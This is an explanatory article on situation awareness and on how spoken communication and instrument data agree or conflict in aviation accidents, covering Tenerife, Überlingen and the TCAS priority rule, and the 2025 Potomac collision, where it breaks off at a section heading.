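# Combining instrument data and human communication in automated vehicles, aircraft, airports and plants

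## Two ways of knowing what is happening: instruments and talk

People who run aircraft, airports, road vehicles and industrial plants find out what is happening in two ways. They read instruments, such as radar, cameras, gauges and alarms, and they listen to what other people tell them. Automated vehicles and aircraft now use both kinds of information too. The two usually agree, but problems arise when they disagree, or when one is missing and nobody allows for it.

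On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. Many airliners had been diverted there because of a bomb at the airport on neighbouring Gran Canaria. They blocked the taxiway, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway. A KLM 747 went to the far end and turned round to take off, while a Pan Am 747 followed it down the runway with orders to leave by the third exit. Low cloud hid both aircraft from the tower, and the airport had no ground radar. The transcript that accompanies *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, shows that the controller worked out where the KLM aircraft was by asking its crew how many taxiways they had passed. They thought they had just passed the fourth. A few minutes later, the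 KLM captain began his takeoff without the controller's clearance while the Pan Am crew were still on the runway counting exits, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after he released the brakes.

In the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation attributed the fundamental cause to four errors by the KLM captain, all involving spoken communication. He took off before the tower had given clearance, and he did not obey its instruction to "stand by for take-off". He did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway, and when his own flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, he answered with an emphatic yes.

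Tenerife is a useful extreme because the tower had almost nothing but *dialogue-based awareness*, the picture that people build from what others say, write or ask. *Sensor-grounded awareness* is the picture they build from instruments. A *divergence* is any difference between the two pictures, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

### Situation awareness in one head and in several

Both terms are variations on situation awareness, an idea that spread from military and civil aviation in the late 1980s. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 in three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is around you, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US military, still starts from her definition.

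A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Just before the collision, the KLM copilot ended a radio call with the words "we're now at take-off". The controller heard the call, so level 1 was in order, but he wrongly took it to mean that the aircraft was standing in its takeoff position. His projection was therefore wrong too, because he expected the aircraft to stay there.

Situation awareness is easier to assess for a single controller or pilot than for a group, for which Endsley uses two measures. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of the matters their jobs have in common. As the National Academies point out, it doesn't help that one team member knows something if the person who needs it does not. The Pan Am crew, for example,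 knew they were on the runway, but the KLM captain did not.

Neville Stanton and his collaborators hold that situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, a view they call distributed situation awareness. Their 2006 definition calls it "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which individuals may hold or devices may capture. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, illustrate the idea with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. On this view, awareness was lost first in the equipment and then among the crew. The aircraft's systems could no longer determine its airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why or what control inputs would help.

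The two camps disagree on three points, and the disagreement is not only about terminology. The first is where awareness is located. Endsley places it in a person's mind and treats a gauge only as a source for it. The second is whether teammates need the same picture. Endsley wants them to share one wherever their tasks overlap, whereas in the distributed account, a pilot and a controller will see the same aircraft differently, and their pictures only need to fit together. The third is how to judge awareness. Endsley compares it with the actual situation, but Stanton and colleagues object that people act on the situation and so change what there is to be aware of.

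The two sides have disagreed sharply. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a paper from the distributed side, says in its subtitle that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that her critics had misread her model. In *State-Of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) took the milder position that no single approach fits every problem.

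For accidents like Tenerife, the distributed account is good for first finding where in the system the missing fact was. The Pan Am crew knew it, and for a few seconds it was on the radio. But a fact can't prevent an accident until it reaches the person at the controls, and Endsley's test is whether it did. It seems to me that we can use both accounts without any real contradiction.

The same test applies when one of the parties is a machine. The National Academies expect frequent mismatches between people and AI systems, because the two use different sensors and different models to interpret the world. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) goes further and argues that autonomous systems cannot form shared awareness with people at all, because they have too few responses to match the variety of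 their surroundings, cannot reason about what might have happened instead, and lack feedback like pain and pleasure. The argument is conceptual and has no experimental support, and the claim about what might have happened looks doubtful now that language models handle many what-if questions. Even if the argument holds, a driverless car and a remote helper can still communicate the one fact that matters.

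### Common ground and the readback

People who exchange information need to check that they have understood each other. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how two speakers build common ground, which is what both know and know that the other knows. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of understanding by nodding, answering relevantly or repeating it. They continue until both believe that they understand each other well enough for their purpose. The effort this takes depends on the medium. People at a table can point and watch each other's faces, while people on an aviation radio can't see each other and must speak one at a time.

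In 2005, Gary Klein and colleagues applied the idea to joint activity, work in which each party's actions depend on the other's. In their account, the parties must be able to predict one another, let one another redirect what they are doing, and keep repairing their common ground, because it erodes as the situation changes. The National Academies treat common ground as roughly another name for shared awareness and note that some researchers have found it hard to apply and to measure. The second half of the definition is still useful, because two crews may both know that a runway is occupied, yet one may act dangerously because it wrongly believes that the other knows something different.

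Air traffic controllers and pilots use a fixed routine called the readback to build common ground. The pilot repeats the controller's instruction, and the controller compares the repetition with what he meant and corrects any difference. *Common Ground in coordination* (Kaur, 2017) uses Tenerife as the case for a formal model of how such coordination breaks down and how people repair it. The Tenerife transcript contains examples of the readback both working and failing.

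Asking the controller again helped the Pan Am crew up to a point. He had told them to leave the runway by the third exit, but the captain thought he had heard "first". When the copilot checked, the controller counted "one, two, three". Everyone now agreed on the word "third", but they had not settled which exits counted. According to NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript from the American television series, the third exit on the map would have required a 747 to turn roughly 135 degrees, and the fourth was much easier. One of the crew wondered aloud whether the controller was counting differently, but they did not ask him, and they went past the third exit. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation faulted them for not asking but gave this little weight, because they never reported the runway clear.

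The KLM readback failed in a subtler way. The controller had read out a route clearance, which specifies the path to fly once airborne. It began "you are cleared" and contained the word "takeoff", but it did not give permission to take off. The copilot repeated the route correctly, so the readback succeeded as a check of the route. Then he added that they were "now at take-off". The controller answered "Okay", and after a pause, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you."

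The controller's second sentence was the right correction, but it went out at the same moment as the Pan Am crew's message that they were still taxiing down the runway, and the overlap produced a whistle of about three seconds in the KLM cockpit. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation called the "Okay" incorrect but irrelevant, because the takeoff had begun some six and a half seconds earlier. A readback is therefore a much better test of whether the words got through than of whether both sides mean the same thing by them, and a correction can be heard clearly only if the channel is free. Spain recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leaving a gap in time between a route clearance and a takeoff clearance.

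### What instruments supply, and how they go wrong

Ground radar at Los Rodeos would have shown the controller the KLM aircraft's position and speed, updated every few seconds, without his having to ask. Instruments in general are good at tracking position and rate of change continuously. A controller watching a screen might have seen the aircraft gather speed well before the collision, but the screen would not have shown him that its captain believed he had permission to take off.

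The first way instruments fail is by not covering the place that matters. Los Rodeos had a transmissometer, which measures how far a pilot can see, but it stood near one end of the runway, and the cloud came through in drifting banks. The FAA gives reported visibility as 2 to 3 kilometres seventeen minutes before the collision, 300 metres five minutes before it, and 1 kilometre just after it. Even a correct measurement at one point was a poor guide to visibility along the rest of the runway or over the next five minutes.

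Miscalibration is harder to notice because the instrument still responds normally. An altimeter set to the wrong air pressure registers every climb and descent but shows the wrong height. Instruments can also fail to identify what they detect. If an aircraft's transponder, the radio device that identifies it, stops working, radar can still show where the aircraft is but not which aircraft it is.

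Some instruments measure a proxy for what operators need to know. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the control system withdrew the signal that held the valve open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light was working as designed, but it showed the command, not the valve's position. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone shut another valve in the same line.

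Even a correct reading of the right quantity may not be enough to understand what is happening. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that suffered an engine failure after leaving Singapore in 2010. Debris damaged many systems, and the crew worked through a stream of alerts for more than 90 minutes, sometimes repeating the same actions, while a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft. The alerting logic could not weigh one failure against the rest of the situation. The pilots made progress when they stopped following the list of alerts and asked what still worked. In Endsley's terms, the alerts provided plenty of information for level 1 (perception), but the pilots had to work out level 2 (comprehension) themselves.

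### What talk supplies, and how it goes wrong

Sensors cannot measure permission. A crew has a clearance only once a controller has given it to them in spoken or written words. Talk also conveys intentions. When the Pan Am crew promised to report once they were clear, they told everyone on the frequency that they were not clear yet and that another message would follow. Talk can also convey reasons that radar cannot show. The KLM captain had spoken by radio to his company in Amsterdam about strict new Dutch limits on duty time, and investigators thought the approaching deadline weighed on him. People can also report things that no instrument covers, such as smoke, a strange noise or a passenger who has changed her mind about boarding.

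The weaknesses of speech all appear in the last minutes of the transcript. Two transmissions blocked each other. "Cleared" and "at take-off" each had two meanings. The controller called KLM 4805 "8705" and Pan Am 1736 "7136". The crews answered anyway because they could tell whom he meant, and the mistakes did no harm that day. The same tolerance would let a crew accept a clearance meant for another aircraft. Speech is also slow. By the time the tower replied to "we're now at take-off", the KLM engines were already accelerating.

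Expectation does the most damage, I suspect because it works on messages that arrive intact.

The controller had not cleared anyone for takeoff, so he did not take the phrase to mean that the aircraft was taking off. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first played the tower recording together, hardly anyone understood it that way either, even though they knew what had happened. The investigators found that the KLM crew's focus on the thickening fog left them less able to take in what they heard. The flight engineer did take it in and asked twice whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear, but he did not ask again after the captain answered, "Oh, yes." According to the FAA, the investigators thought the captain's great prestige may have kept the other two crew members from pressing him.

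Instruments and talk therefore tend to produce different kinds of error. People who mishear a message usually hear something closer to what they already believed, whereas a faulty gauge's error doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. This makes a misheard message harder for the listener to notice than a faulty reading.

### Five forms of divergence

The pictures from the two sources can part company in five ways.

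1. One source is silent. At Los Rodeos no instrument tracked aircraft on the ground, so nothing could contradict what the crews said or what the tower took them to mean. The reverse happens when an aircraft with a dead radio still shows on radar.
2. One source is wrong. A controller reads the wrong flight number aloud while the label on his screen has the right one, or a mis-set altimeter shows a safe height while a correct warning comes over the radio.
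3. Both are wrong from a common cause. An operator at Three Mile Island who told a colleague that the valve was shut would only have been passing on the light. The spoken report would have sounded like confirmation and added no evidence.
4. Both are right, but nobody compares them. The KLM engine gauges showed takeoff power, and the Pan Am crew's report that they were on the runway was true. The tower had the report without the gauges. The KLM captain had both within reach and did not put them together.
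5. Someone notices the conflict too late. The Pan Am crew saw the KLM aircraft coming out of the fog about nine and a half seconds before impact, and their captain opened the throttles to get off the runway, without enough time to do it.

A single accident can pass through several of these forms, and the last two may be only seconds apart. The KLM flight engineer first asked his question about fifteen seconds before the impact and eleven seconds before the copilot called V1, the speed above which a crew is committed to taking off. The recordings do not show whether braking when he asked would have stopped the aircraft short of the other 747.

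## The Überlingen collision of 2002 and the rule that followed

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, a German town near Lake Constance. Unlike the crews and controller at Tenerife, who depended almost entirely on speech, the controller had both aircraft on radar and each aircraft carried a working collision-avoidance system. One was a Tupolev 154 taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 people died. In the last minute, the Tupolev's crew received an instruction from the controller to descend and one from the collision-avoidance system to climb, and they descended.

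Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation, the BFU, reconstructed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Fire and impact had destroyed the Boeing's collision-avoidance computer, but the investigators recovered some of the Boeing's data from the Tupolev's computer, because each computer stores data about the other aircraft.

### How TCAS works

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which works independently of controllers and ground equipment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The computer uses successive replies to work out how fast the two aircraft are closing and whether the other one is climbing or descending.

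TCAS measures danger in time, because 7 miles is plenty of room between two light aircraft and very little between two jets. The basic calculation is

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft on a collision course, 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, will meet in 7/720 of an hour, or 35 seconds. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* when about 48 seconds remain and a *resolution advisory* when about 35 remain, provided it also predicts that the aircraft will pass too close vertically. At Überlingen, the resolution advisories came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart. The BFU put the closing speed at 702 to 718 knots, which gives about 36 seconds, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds later.

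A traffic advisory is a synthetic voice saying "traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on a display. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they should not manoeuvre on it alone. A resolution advisory is a command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. TCAS never commands a turn. When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS is designed to avoid making the two paths cross, so it told the Boeing's crew to descend because their aircraft was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev.

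The design assumes that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With roughly 30 seconds left after the reaction time, the aircraft would have ended up about 1,400 or 1,500 feet apart if both crews had complied. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also found in simulations that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

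### The last minute

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and were discussing it. Five people sat in the cockpit. The pilot flying was a captain under supervision, and the instructor beside him, who was also the company's chief pilot, was in command. The copilot sat behind with no official duties on that flight. The table combines the BFU's narrative with its transcripts from both cockpits.

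| Seconds before impact | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic". The copilot has just left his seat for the lavatory |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet quickly, because of crossing traffic | The instructor orders a descent before the controller has finished | |
| 36 | Finishes the instruction | The pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend". The captain begins to comply about two seconds later |
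| 33 | | The copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | The instructor acknowledges it at once | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 19 | Reports traffic at 2 o'clock and 36,000 feet. It is at 10 o'clock and already lower | The instructor asks where it is | |
| 13 | Is dealing with an Airbus on another frequency | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" |
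| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb". The copilot repeats that it says "climb" | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend only seven seconds before TCAS advised them to climb. The earlier traffic advisory had led them to expect a manoeuvre, and his instruction fitted that expectation, so they were already starting down when the TCAS advice came. Six seconds after that advice the pilot pulled back on the control column, but the BFU thought he was probably only moderating the descent. The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the argument in the cockpit. As at Tenerife, a crew member who was not flying had noticed the problem and raised it twice.

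Visibility was good, and the Tupolev's commander had apparently seen the Boeing's lights 56 seconds before impact, but on a dark night at that height nobody could judge its altitude or flight path by eye. An aircraft on a collision course also looks small until very late. The BFU calculated that the Boeing's apparent size was 2.3 thousandths of a radian when the resolution advisories came, and only about 10 thousandths eight seconds before impact. The controller then gave the wrong direction for the Boeing, so the instructor searched the wrong side of the sky.

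Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would probably have worked on its own. The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. The controller and TCAS had both detected the danger and had roughly correct positions for the aircraft, but their instructions conflicted, and no one person knew about both plans in time to choose one for both aircraft.

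Switzerland, whose air traffic service was in charge of the airspace, asked the BFU to publish an additional cause. The Tupolev had descended through its assigned level of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute and collided 110 feet below it, so its crew had not fully followed the controller's instruction either.

### What the controller could and could not see

The controller could not see the advisories because nobody had activated the TCAS equipment's automatic link for sending them to the ground. He could have worked out that the Boeing was descending from its altitude on the radar screen, but the screen updated only every 12 seconds. Twenty seconds before impact, it still showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, which was within tolerance for level flight. He saw the Tupolev start to descend and considered the problem solved.

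The remaining source was the Boeing crew's radio report. Company rules required it "as soon as practicable", and the crew made it 23 seconds after the advisory, because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency for part of that time. The report overlapped with a call to the controller on another frequency from an Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, and he never heard the words "TCAS descent".

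The controller was also doing several people's jobs. Another controller had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, 20 minutes before the collision, under an unofficial arrangement that management had tolerated for years. This left him with only an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. When the delayed Airbus appeared, he had to work at two adjacent desks, with two frequencies and two radar screens set to different scales. A coordinator and a systems manager were in the control room to help with maintenance that night, but nobody had told him why they were there.

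Because of maintenance, the controller's radar was running in a fallback mode without the visual short-term conflict alert, which warns when two aircraft are about to get too close. The audible alert sounded 32 seconds before impact, but nobody in the room heard it, and later tests found no fault. The main telephone system was also switched off, and the backup had a defect. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, and these attempts took attention he needed for the other two aircraft.

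A conflict alert warned controllers at Karlsruhe, in Germany, 128 seconds before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The BFU calculated that an instruction to the Tupolev at 21:33:49, at an ordinary rate of descent, would have kept the required separation. Karlsruhe's alert came 25 seconds before that, so a working telephone might have given Zurich just enough time. The rules did not allow the Karlsruhe controllers to call the aircraft on the emergency frequency without first coordinating with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

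The Swiss company's procedures for working a sector alone called for working radar, telephones and visual conflict alert. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, argued in its published comments that management should have compared the planned maintenance with those conditions and kept two controllers on duty. That seems right, because each missing safeguard was tolerable if the others were in place, and the controller on duty, who was best placed to notice that several were missing at once, was too busy to do so.

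### What the rules told pilots in 2002

Documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, gave pilots support for obeying either TCAS or the controller. Under ICAO's procedures, TCAS was there to "assist" pilots, and nothing should prevent a captain from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. ICAO also warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but that warning was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. Controllers were told not to alter an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported an advisory, but ICAO had no clear procedure for when an advisory and a controller's instruction arrived together.

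The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent too. It described the correct execution of controllers' instructions, together with looking out, as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. One of its tables listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation, but another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to the advisory. Even the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control but told pilots not to delay or modify their response to it. Russia's national rules also favoured descending. A pilot converging with an aircraft on his left at the same level was supposed to descend, and the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The BFU thought right-of-way rules had no practical significance in this case, but descending can hardly have felt strange to a crew trained under that rule.

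The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had learned from FAA material and had practised advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a course with a test and some familiarisation in a parked aircraft, but their company had no simulator with TCAS and reported that they had never experienced an advisory in flight. In a 1998 leaflet, the JAA, a body of European aviation authorities, had stated plainly that a pilot who received conflicting orders should follow the advisory, but the leaflet had no legal force for either operator.

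A similar conflict between TCAS and a controller's instruction had nearly caused a collision in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend to avoid a Japan Airlines 747, but read out the 747's flight number by mistake. The 747's captain began to descend, and kept descending after TCAS advised him to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 metres, and the violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people on the 747. The Zurich controller made a different mistake, giving the instruction to the intended aircraft but giving it late. The result was nearly the same because in both cases one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

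### Why the advisory comes first

Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's analysis of the accident, reports that ICAO changed its rules after Überlingen. Since 2003, ICAO has instructed pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The main exception is when complying would endanger the aircraft. For instance, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority.

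The strongest reason for the rule is that TCAS coordinates its advisories. When it advises one crew to climb, it normally advises the other to descend. A controller can also direct both aircraft, but he has to speak to them one at a time and wait for each readback, and the Zurich controller spoke only to the Tupolev. A crew that decides the controller is probably right may be judging sensibly from what it knows, but it can still cause a collision, because the other crew is following an advisory that depends on both crews complying.

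The advisory also rests on newer information. TCAS recalculates the time to closest approach every second, while the radar picture in Zurich was updated every 12 seconds. The controller's second instruction came seven seconds after the advisory but was based on an older picture, so obeying whichever message arrived last would not have meant acting on the newest information.

Spoken instructions also take time. The controller's first instruction took nearly eight seconds to say, and when he finished, the crew had 36 seconds left before the collision. The BFU argued that checking with the controller after an advisory would defeat the purpose of having one.

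A controller knows things that TCAS cannot detect, such as the position of an aircraft without a transponder or the intentions of a third crew. This is a good reason for controllers to manage traffic in the minutes before an advisory, but not for crews to follow a controller over TCAS once one sounds. By then, the controller has usually failed to keep the aircraft apart and seldom has time to explain what he knows.

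Russia raised a subtler objection in comments that the BFU published. The Boeing's crew were on the same frequency and could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend, so Russia argued that they had a real chance to avoid the collision. With hindsight they did, but to use it they would have had to recognise, from an exchange addressed to someone else, that the other aircraft was the one on their display, that its crew were disobeying their own TCAS, and that they would continue to do so. If crews regularly second-guessed one another like this, nobody could rely on TCAS to coordinate their manoeuvres. The BFU held that TCAS only makes sense if crews worldwide comply with it.

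### Where the rule strains

Pilots do not always follow the rule. On 10 June 2011, near Fribourg in Switzerland, an air traffic control error put a Germanwings Airbus A319 and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting paths. Their TCAS units issued coordinated resolution advisories, and the business jet's advisory was to climb. While it was still in force, the controller cleared the jet to descend, and its crew did so, against their company's procedures. The aircraft passed about 0.6 nautical miles apart at nearly the same height, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at the airline, and the investigators could not explain why they descended. One likely reason is that a controller addresses a crew by name and expects an answer. Pilots also follow controllers' instructions throughout their careers, but many rarely hear a resolution advisory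 outside a simulator.

Pilots' measured compliance with TCAS advisories has been poor. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which tests TCAS for the FAA, reported in 2007 that only 13% of pilots' responses in the airspace around Boston were as prompt and vigorous as the design assumes. In 63% of cases the pilots moved the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way. These figures probably overstate the danger, since some pilots would have had the other aircraft in sight and seen that they would miss it. They also come from one busy area and are not a world average. Still, a pilot who can see the other aircraft does not know what its TCAS has advised, so moving the opposite way is risky even when the pilot is confident. IATA, the airlines' association, now publishes *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*,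 guidance on how airlines can measure compliance from their own flight data.

In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA lists concern about leaving a clearance and fear of later FAA scrutiny among the reasons pilots are reluctant to follow a collision-avoidance advisory. It adds that a crew who do not respond are in effect taking over responsibility for safe separation.

Unnecessary advisories make compliance harder to maintain. An aircraft may be climbing fast towards its cleared level, 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS does not receive the clearance, so it projects the climb past that level and may issue an advisory, even though the controller, who knows the clearance, sees nothing wrong. Some advisories concern aircraft that do not exist. Crews approaching Washington's National airport received such alerts in March 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that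 the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment on frequencies that TCAS uses.

Crews are still better off complying, because they usually cannot tell a false advisory from a real one in five seconds, and an unnecessary climb generally does far less harm than a collision. But every false alarm gives pilots a reason to hesitate next time. The rule also does not help when TCAS issues no resolution advisory. The system suppresses these advisories below roughly 1,000 feet, which is why it issued none before the Washington collision of 2025.

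People have long disagreed over whether controllers should see TCAS advisories on their screens. Controllers had misgivings about TCAS almost from the start. The NTSB (1993), the US accident investigation board, thought some of these misgivings appeared well founded and others might stem from the FAA's failure to train controllers in time. The case for showing advisories is clear from Überlingen, where the controller contradicted one without knowing it existed.

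One argument against displaying TCAS advisories to controllers is that the message shows what TCAS has advised, not what the pilot is doing. A controller who saw "climb" beside the Tupolev might have assumed that it was climbing. Under ICAO's procedures, the controller also stops being responsible for separation once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, and he normally learns this from the pilot. If the screen shows an advisory before the pilot reports it, it is unclear whether the controller should stop issuing instructions at once. The advisory would also not always appear in time. Judging by when the Zurich radar picture updated, an advisory sent with it could have appeared about three seconds before the controller repeated his instruction, which might have stopped him if he had been looking at the right part of the screen. On balance, the display seems worth having,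 so long as controllers treat it as a reason not to issue instructions and never as proof that the crew has complied.

### Changes to the machine

In 2002, TCAS could already reverse its advisories, telling an aircraft to climb after first telling it to descend. The designers had set strict conditions for this, because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust the system. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four had to remain before closest approach. The system had to predict more separation in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically already, in the new direction. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended at nearly the same altitude, so the last condition was never met.

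European specialists had anticipated this weakness and developed a modification before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the collision with this modification, TCAS reversed the advisories, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had responded. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a revised version, CP112E, was proposed in 2004, and the laboratory and an FAA technical centre then evaluated it. The improved reversal logic became part of TCAS version 7.1. That version also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", which the FAA considered a clearer instruction to reduce the rate of climb or descent. According to a later FAA summary, ICAO required version 7.1 on new installations from 2014 and on existing ones from 2017.

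Better reversals reduce the danger when one crew disobeys the system, but disobeying is still unsafe because the crew that obeyed has to receive a second command, believe it and change direction with less time left.

To reduce the delay in pilots' responses, Airbus developed an autopilot for the A380 that flies the resolution advisory itself. It was certified in 2009, and Airbus later offered the function on other models. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can take over. Automating it removes most of the reaction time and much of the temptation to respond too gently. If a controller gives a contrary instruction, the aircraft still follows TCAS unless the crew intervenes, whereas the Tupolev's pilots had to fly the advisory themselves.

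TCAS chooses advisories using rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over decades. ACAS X, its intended successor, looks them up in tables calculated in advance. To produce these tables, developers built a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, including those in which pilots respond late or not at all, and assigned penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals. An optimisation program then calculates the best advisory for each situation. ACAS X should therefore give fewer unnecessary advisories for the same level of protection, though that depends on how well the model matches real traffic and pilots.

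The US standards body RTCA published the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018, and one for large drones followed in 2020. Manufacturers can therefore build ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS, but the ICAO and European requirements in the FAA's summary are for TCAS version 7.1. Both systems will be in use for many years, so ACAS Xa has to coordinate its advisories with older TCAS units. Pilots hear much the same commands from either system, and the same rule about obeying them applies.

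## The Washington collision of 2025 and separation agreed by radio

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. PSA Airlines was flying the jet from Wichita, Kansas, as American Airlines flight 5342. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the sky was clear and the tower's radar was tracking both aircraft. The controller relied on a pilot's word that he could see the other aircraft. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had received two conflicting instructions, but here the one instruction that might have kept the aircraft apart never reached the crew who needed it.

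### How visual separation works

In the airspace around the airport, controllers ordinarily have to keep an airliner and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Visual separation lets them set those distances aside. The controller points out the other aircraft, the pilot reports having it in sight and asks for visual separation, and the controller approves. From then on the pilot is responsible for staying clear and decides how much room is enough, because the procedure has no minimum distance. (In another version, the tower controller watches both aircraft and directs them.)

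Visual separation depends on the pilot's report being true, and the controller cannot see what the pilot is looking at. But the procedure saves a great deal of time. Helicopters followed the Potomac on charted routes, one of which ran beneath the approach to runway 33. Keeping the standard distances would often have forced helicopters to wait or airliners to make another approach, and one controller testified that visual separation was "paramount" to efficient operations.

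In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), described how both pilots and controllers had drifted from the rules. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a traffic call before he had found the traffic, if he knew it was far away. In November 2024, auditors in the tower noticed a few occasions when a controller told an airliner's crew that a helicopter had them in sight, although the helicopter's crew had not yet reported seeing anything. These shortcuts usually did no harm, but controllers could rely less and less on "traffic in sight" to mean that a pilot had seen the other aircraft.

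FAA radar records show 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on these routes and an airplane came within 500 feet of each other, but the FAA had not searched the records for such encounters. A separate automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period.

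### What the helicopter crew said they saw

The helicopter, call sign PAT25, was flying south along the river on an annual check of its pilot's skill with night-vision goggles. She flew while an instructor beside her handled the radio and looked out for traffic. The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south. To make room for departures, the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which meant turning right off the straight approach, then back left across the river.

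Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told PAT25 that a CRJ (the jet's type) was just south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, circling to runway 33. The instructor replied almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart.

The instructor probably did see an aircraft. Five airliners were approaching from the south, between 3 and 20 miles away, and from the helicopter they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. When investigators watched similar traffic through goggles, they found it hard to tell which airplane was nearest the bridge. Homendy said the board had concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and had likely picked out the wrong aircraft.

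Nobody survived to confirm this, so the evidence is indirect. He answered very fast, and he never pointed the jet out to the pilot, although the two had discussed other traffic at length earlier in the flight. The best clue is that six seconds before the collision he asked her to "kinda come left" and said he thought this was why the controller was asking. Going left would have taken them away from traffic for runway 1, which was on their right, but the jet was coming from the left. Only 5 to 7% of the airport's northbound arrivals in the previous year had used runway 33, so he had good reason to expect traffic on the right.

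He was also unlikely to discover the mistake by chance. In the last half minute, he would have had to turn his head to the left to see the jet through his goggles. Two aircraft on a collision course also barely move in each other's windows, and movement is what usually catches the eye.

### The words that did not arrive

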